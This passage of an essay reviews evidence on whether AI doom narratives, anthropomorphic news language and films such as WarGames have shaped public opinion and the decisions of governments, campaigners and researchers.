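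In 2020, Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested the belief that negative news coverage, including its alleged use of Terminator images, caused public concern about AI. They named this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" because they thought it could discourage scientists from talking to journalists and the public. They used software to measure the tone of news about AI from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for the claim that the coverage was generally negative. Their result agrees with Fast and Horvitz's, but neither study analyzed the pictures.

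### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same concern about stories of superintelligence. One thought such stories were easy to talk about because they were vivid, but that this didn't mean they described the greatest risk.

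Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether narratives about existential risk distract newspaper readers from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

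The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and openings in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in topic but sound equally sensational.

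Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. The figures in the middle column are from February for capability and from May for likelihood and impact.

| Belief | First result | Result in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
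| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a great impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people about a quarter of a point more inclined to think AI could cause existential harm. Only one of the six numbers in the last three rows is negative, whereas we would expect most of them to be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harm. In all four groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

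In the May experiment, as the critics had predicted, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The larger June experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be too small to matter much even if it were real.

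After the same correction, only three of the positive results in the table remain significant: both results for existential harm and the February result for immediate harm. So the experiments don't show that warnings about extinction make people more worried about everything either.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study. Any bias she had probably didn't favour people who worry about extinction, which makes the result more convincing.

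However, ratings may not show whether long-term risks draw attention away from present ones, because people can rate every risk highly but have limited time to read the news. Someone could rate bias as serious as before and never click on another article about it. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes makes the more cautious claim that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

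### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

News reports that portray machines as having a will of their own depend on verbs such as "decide", "want" and "know". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested whether such language changes people's views, in an experiment run between January and May 2026. Researchers recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who did well enough on a reading test.

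Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a briefing packet of seven or eight pages. Each packet was about either language models, such as those behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each subject, the researchers edited the same articles into two versions. One version says that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other has "the mechanisms behind them".

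Another 97 of the 815 people read the "Doomsday" packet, a set of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. It was meant to test whether one reading session could change anyone's mind.

The researchers reported their results as Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if there is an effect ÷ probability of the results if there is none

A factor of 10 means the results are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there isn't, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. The Doomsday packet changed some beliefs but not others.

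| Belief | Change after the Doomsday packet | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | More negative | About 147,000 to 1 for a change |
| Safety testing can prevent harm | Less confident | 37 to 1 for a change |
| AI will replace human workers | Little or none | 7 to 1 against a change |
| The user is responsible for harm | Little or none | 5 to 1 against a change |
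| The developer is responsible for harm | Little or none | 3 to 1 against a change |
| Humans may lose control of AI | Unclear | Inconclusive |

Surprisingly, articles about catastrophe had no clear effect on beliefs about losing control of AI. The sample may have been too small, or the participants may already have had firm opinions.

The change in answers about control might also come from the questions themselves, because the researchers asked different ones before and after the reading to avoid repetition. The same problem affects the result for safety testing. The finding about society is much more reliable, because it comes from a single question and the evidence for a change is overwhelming.

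Using human-sounding rather than mechanical language made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was unclear for the other, which was whether AI would equal human teachers. The problem with the questions doesn't affect these comparisons, since both groups answered the same ones.

People who read that AI "thinks" didn't place noticeably less responsibility on developers, which may somewhat reassure anyone who shares Johnson and Verdicchio's concern. But the questions about responsibility described ordinary cases, such as a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, and the two versions of each packet contained the same facts. A report on the Hugging Face attack that omitted OpenAI's mistakes would differ from a complete report in its facts as well as its verbs, and could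 have a much larger effect on whom readers blame.

The participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words. After the Doomsday packet, they described the chatbot in more human terms. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the published Bayes factor is only 2.7, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.9 weak. One of these may be a misprint.

### Which warnings get people's attention?

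Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied frames in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* because they want the public to demand policies that reduce the risks of AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set.

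Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this may be because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find accelerating change hard to imagine, and respond better to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but a parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot.

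The method ranks themes against each other, so one had to come last even if all of them were persuasive. The test therefore can't show that warnings about extinction fail to persuade people, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that they have some effect. The test also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have made losing control of AI seem less abstract.

People who choose to hear about extinction may respond differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University. Beforehand, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that share could rise little. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85% (about 11 people). The survey had no comparison group, and some respondents may have wanted to be polite to the speakers.

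### Can one risk crowd out another?

Even if readers can worry about two things at once, newspapers and funders have limited space and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, regulation and the agendas of institutions.

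The critics' argument depends on several steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version, in which talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which then distract people from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, the money wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect bias or fraud.

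The figures from 27 countries put a rough limit on how much coverage of extinction could have displaced coverage of other harms. If editors had replaced all of the roughly 1,180 articles that mentioned existential risk with articles about present harms, they would have added about 8% to the other 15,130 articles about harm. The real gain would have been smaller, because some of the 1,180 also discussed present harms.

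This calculation gives every article equal weight, although a front-page story can get far more public attention than twenty short reports on the business pages. It also can't show what happened in individual weeks, or whether an editor who had just published a story about extinction turned down one about discrimination. Researchers would need records of the stories newspapers rejected to test that directly.

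The distraction claim is therefore weak for readers and doubtful for the news as a whole, but it could still be true of particular institutions. If a regulator's six staff spend half their time on superintelligence, it has the equivalent of three people left for everything else, whatever the public thinks.

### What a short experiment can miss

All of these experiments measured opinions soon after people had read something, while real readers see news about AI for years. A simple model shows how misleading the short-term effect could be. Suppose each week's news changes a belief by *b* points, and a share *r* of any change is left a week later. If the coverage continues, the total effect approaches

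*b* ÷ (1 − *r*)

| | Effect of one week's news (*b*) | Share left a week later (*r*) | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but brief | 0.25 points | 20% | 0.31 points |
| Weak but lasting | 0.01 points | 99% | 1 point |

The numbers are only illustrative, although 0.25 is about what Hoes and Gilardi found for existential harm. Their June experiment had a margin of error of roughly 0.1 points on its five-point questions, so it could easily detect the strong effect but would miss the weak one. Yet after three years the weak effect would reach 0.8 points, about three times the strong one. An experiment could also overestimate the lasting effect if people tire of warnings and stop reacting to them.

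Like the audiences in studies of films, the people in the control groups already knew the subject. AI and extinction had been in the headlines for a year by February 2024, so the experiment could measure only the effect of five more headlines.

Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read. Someone who finds the idea of extinction ridiculous will probably skip the article, while someone who finds it frightening may read ten more and send them to friends. Readers may also see the Hugging Face attack framed as a machine rebellion and as corporate carelessness on the same day, and nobody has tested which frame has the more lasting effect.

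Researchers could run a more realistic experiment by giving several thousand people a free daily news summary for six months. The summaries would report the same events, but randomly chosen groups would get versions that emphasised the machines, the companies or the harm to ordinary people. The researchers could record which articles people opened and what they believed, then ask about their beliefs again six months after the summaries stopped. If readers of the version that emphasised machines opened fewer articles on discrimination or fraud than the other groups did, that would be the best evidence so far that one risk can distract people from another.

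## Have these stories influenced governments, campaigners and researchers?

A film that changes few minds can still matter if the president is among its viewers. Stories about powerful viewers are popular, but they often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence: that someone saw or mentioned a film, that they said it mattered to them, and that they would have decided differently without it. A senator who mentions Skynet in one of the AI debates of 2026 shows only that they know *The Terminator*. They may simply be using the reference to help listeners remember a point that an adviser wrote down months before.

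### *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a computer he thinks belongs to a games company and starts a game of nuclear war. The computer belongs to NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America. It can't tell the game from reality and nearly launches real missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan used interviews with participants and documents from Ronald Reagan's presidential library to reconstruct what happened after the film came out. His account, Kaplan (2016), *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, is much better evidence than most anecdotes of this kind.

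Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, the president's country retreat, on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes and described the plot at length, while some of the politicians tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

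Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos and studies, and in September 1984 he signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security. The directive warned that foreign powers were already hacking extensively into the new machines that government and industry were buying. It also put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting every computer in the country, including private ones. Congress didn't want a spy agency in that role and passed a law overriding the directive.

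Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists had known about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the military, had warned that people would be able to break into computers on a shared network. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's and a former NSA analyst. He knew that the NSA was hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he expected those countries to do the same to the United States. Computers were spreading so fast that the government would probably have adopted some policy on computer security without the film. But Ware's warning had changed little in 16 years, so the film very likely brought the decision forward, though nobody can say by how long.

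Ware had also helped with the film. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked him whether an outsider could reach NORAD's computer by telephone. He told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker arranged the Camp David screening by calling Nancy Reagan's office. The Reagans had been regular guests at his parents' dinner parties when he was a child. The screening brought the president an expert's warning that had failed to get through official channels.

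David Kirby found that many scientists who advise film-makers hope to frighten the public into supporting action on a real problem. He calls this the "WarGames effect". If the scientists succeed, crediting a policy change to fiction alone is misleading, because the experts used the fiction to get attention.

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that congressional committees also watched clips from the film while considering bills against hacking, and that people at the time described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those bills led to the first federal laws against hacking. Politicians evidently found the film useful, but this doesn't show that any of them would have voted differently without it.

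Short versions of the story leave out much of this. For example, an Associated Press guide to films about AI, published by WTOP, a Washington radio station, goes straight from Reagan's question to early security measures for government computers. It doesn't mention Ware or the argument with Congress.

*WarGames* is the best-documented case of a film about a dangerous machine affecting policy, but the directive was about people breaking into computers. It didn't deal with the danger in the second half of the film, a computer that keeps trying to win a nuclear war because someone asked it to play.

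### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government and told officials to write guidance on labelling AI-generated material. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the first of the two films about the Entity, one weekend at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

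Reed's remark is good evidence that Biden saw the film, some evidence that it made an impression, and very weak evidence that it changed the order. Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and several companies had promised to take safety measures. In June, before the film came out, Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. He had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software imitate a person's voice from three seconds of recording. Fortune (2023) notes that the film premiered on 12 July, that it is unclear when Biden watched it, and that the order was months in the making.

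Boak and O'Brien report that the fake pictures and voices led Biden to give priority to labelling in the order, but they do not directly connect the film with it. The two influences would be hard to separate completely, since the Entity also imitates a friend's voice to mislead the hero.

Other outlets soon repeated the anecdote as if the film had caused Biden's concern about AI. According to one headline, he "apparently started taking AI seriously" after watching it. In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner collected six such headlines and found that none of the articles added any information about the order to the original report. Drezner is open to the idea that popular culture can influence policy, and teaches a course that covers both, but he calls the film's role "modest at best". He also suspects that it affected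 Reed more than Biden.

### The vice president and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* on his podcast (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). One of his opening questions was when Skynet would be fully operational. Soon afterwards Vice President JD Vance told Douthat on the same podcast that he was worried about the subject and had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on".

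Vance himself has said that he read the scenario, and Rodriguez and Cox also name him among its millions of readers. He is the only senior American official whose reading of it is well documented, so there is not enough evidence to say that officials in general have read it.

It is much harder to tell whether *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he had warned against overregulation and emphasised the benefits of AI, as Miles Brundage describes in *Emergency blog post*. When Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Supporters of a pause could be encouraged that he didn't reject the idea. But worry about China was common in Washington long before the scenario, and readers can find support for that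 worry in its story of an American company racing a Chinese rival.

Kokotajlo's team has since tried to make its preference clearer. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox introduce, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

| | Saw or read it | Said it mattered | Would a decision have differed without it? |
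|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, *WarGames* | Yes, on 4 June 1983 | He asked whether it could happen, and his staff investigated | Probably in timing; Congress later changed the content |
| Biden, *Dead Reckoning* | Yes, at some point before the order | Reed said it gave Biden more to worry about | Probably not; the work was already under way |
| Vance, *AI 2027* | Yes, by his own account | He said he was worried about the subject | Unknown; he described his opinions, not a decision |

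Reagan responded to the film by asking a factual question that a particular person had to answer. He also seems to have had no firm opinion on computer security. He did have firm opinions on nuclear weapons, and Mark Weinberg, a press officer who was at the screening, denies in MEL Magazine that films shaped Reagan's policy on them or on the Soviet Union. Weinberg was loyal to Reagan and may not want people to think that Hollywood guided the president. Still, a film plausibly has more influence when its viewer has hardly thought about the subject. If so, films about AI may have had their best chance of influencing politicians before 2023, since a president now hears about AI from many other sources.

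### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Critics accuse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of using Hollywood to frighten people. Charli Carpenter, who ran the survey experiment on "killer robots" with Kevin Young, also studied the campaign, interviewing leading activists and observing important campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) describes the history of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. The network of scientists and philosophers that raised the issue in 2009 was mainly concerned about the laws of war. One of its founders, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, couldn't see how a robot would distinguish soldiers from civilians. Article 36, the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban, made a similar legal argument.

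Fiction seems to have held the campaign back at first, the opposite of the effect the critics assume. When the scientists asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because the hype around such weapons made them afraid that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of scaremongering. The campaign didn't begin until April 2013. This is better evidence of a changed decision than the cases of Biden and Vance, since the groups refused because of the weapons' public image.

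The campaigners then chose the name "killer robots" partly because they couldn't avoid the comparison. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and their first press release said they weren't talking about the Terminator. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate. Carpenter reports that the speakers who referred to science fiction wanted to portray the campaigners' arguments as hype. One expert showed a picture from *Terminator 2* at the start of his slides and then promised to be objective.

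Campaigners had an obvious reason to play down any influence from films, because their opponents were using films to discredit them. Carpenter's observations help with this problem, but they show what people argued in public, not what first made them care. In an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin, Liz O'Sullivan, who advises the campaign, began explaining what first made her care by saying that she grew up in a science fiction family with *Star Trek* always on. She may not be typical, but her answer shows that a campaigner can make legal arguments and also have grown up with science fiction.

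Fiction could also affect how people on opposite sides treat each other. In January 2013 Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch but acting in a personal capacity, made a satirical *Terminator* video for a debate with lawyers who opposed a ban. Carpenter wrote about the video in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013) and suggested that such jokes work as a "socio-ideational lubricant". People who disagree about whether a weapon should exist can laugh at the same reference, which makes the argument less bitter and reminds them that they share a small community. She offered this as an idea early in her research, and one video can't show how often it happens.

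The same post discusses four other effects that the political scientists Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann proposed. Popular culture might fill a gap when decision-makers know nothing about an issue, give people general knowledge that they apply to politics, supply a metaphor that makes a policy more appealing, or make a political idea seem familiar before anyone argues for it. Carpenter asked how a researcher could tell some of these apart in practice. To show that a metaphor made a policy more appealing, for instance, a researcher has to find the metaphor in a speech and also measure whether it made the audience more persuaded.

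### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. Their pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, identifies six areas in which literature plays a part: focusing their research, choosing a career, forming a community, communicating with others, thinking about ethics, and imagining the societies AI might lead to.

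*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction influencing researchers. One researcher said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) had made his team think about a "cooler interface", though it hadn't given them their ideas. Another went into robotics largely because of Asimov's stories, whose heroine, Susan Calvin, is a robot psychologist. Some of the books had nothing to do with machines. A researcher who worked on computers and emotion said Agatha Christie's detective novels had improved her understanding of people, and another interviewee mentioned *Madame Bovary* as a help in thinking about ethics.

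Dillon says direct influence, in which a scientist builds something because it appeared in a story, is "very rare". Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in 1945, although people often say he invented it in his fiction. His fictional space elevator did inspire Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying, without success, to design a way of hauling things into space.

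All 20 interviewees were AI researchers, so the study can't show how many people loved Asimov as teenagers and went into other fields. It also can't show whether the roboticist would have chosen another career without Asimov.

Dillon's examples don't include a researcher who learned from a story that a powerful AI would have a single goal. *The Terminator* comes up mainly because researchers have to deal with it when they talk to the public, either as a starting point or as a contrast to their work. When researchers imagined future societies, they were more likely to mention books such as Banks's Culture novels.

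The shared reading may also affect who feels at home in the field. One major British AI centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon notes that the stories researchers share seem to be mostly by white British and American men. Knowing these stories can help a newcomer join the conversation, but someone who grew up with other books may feel excluded.
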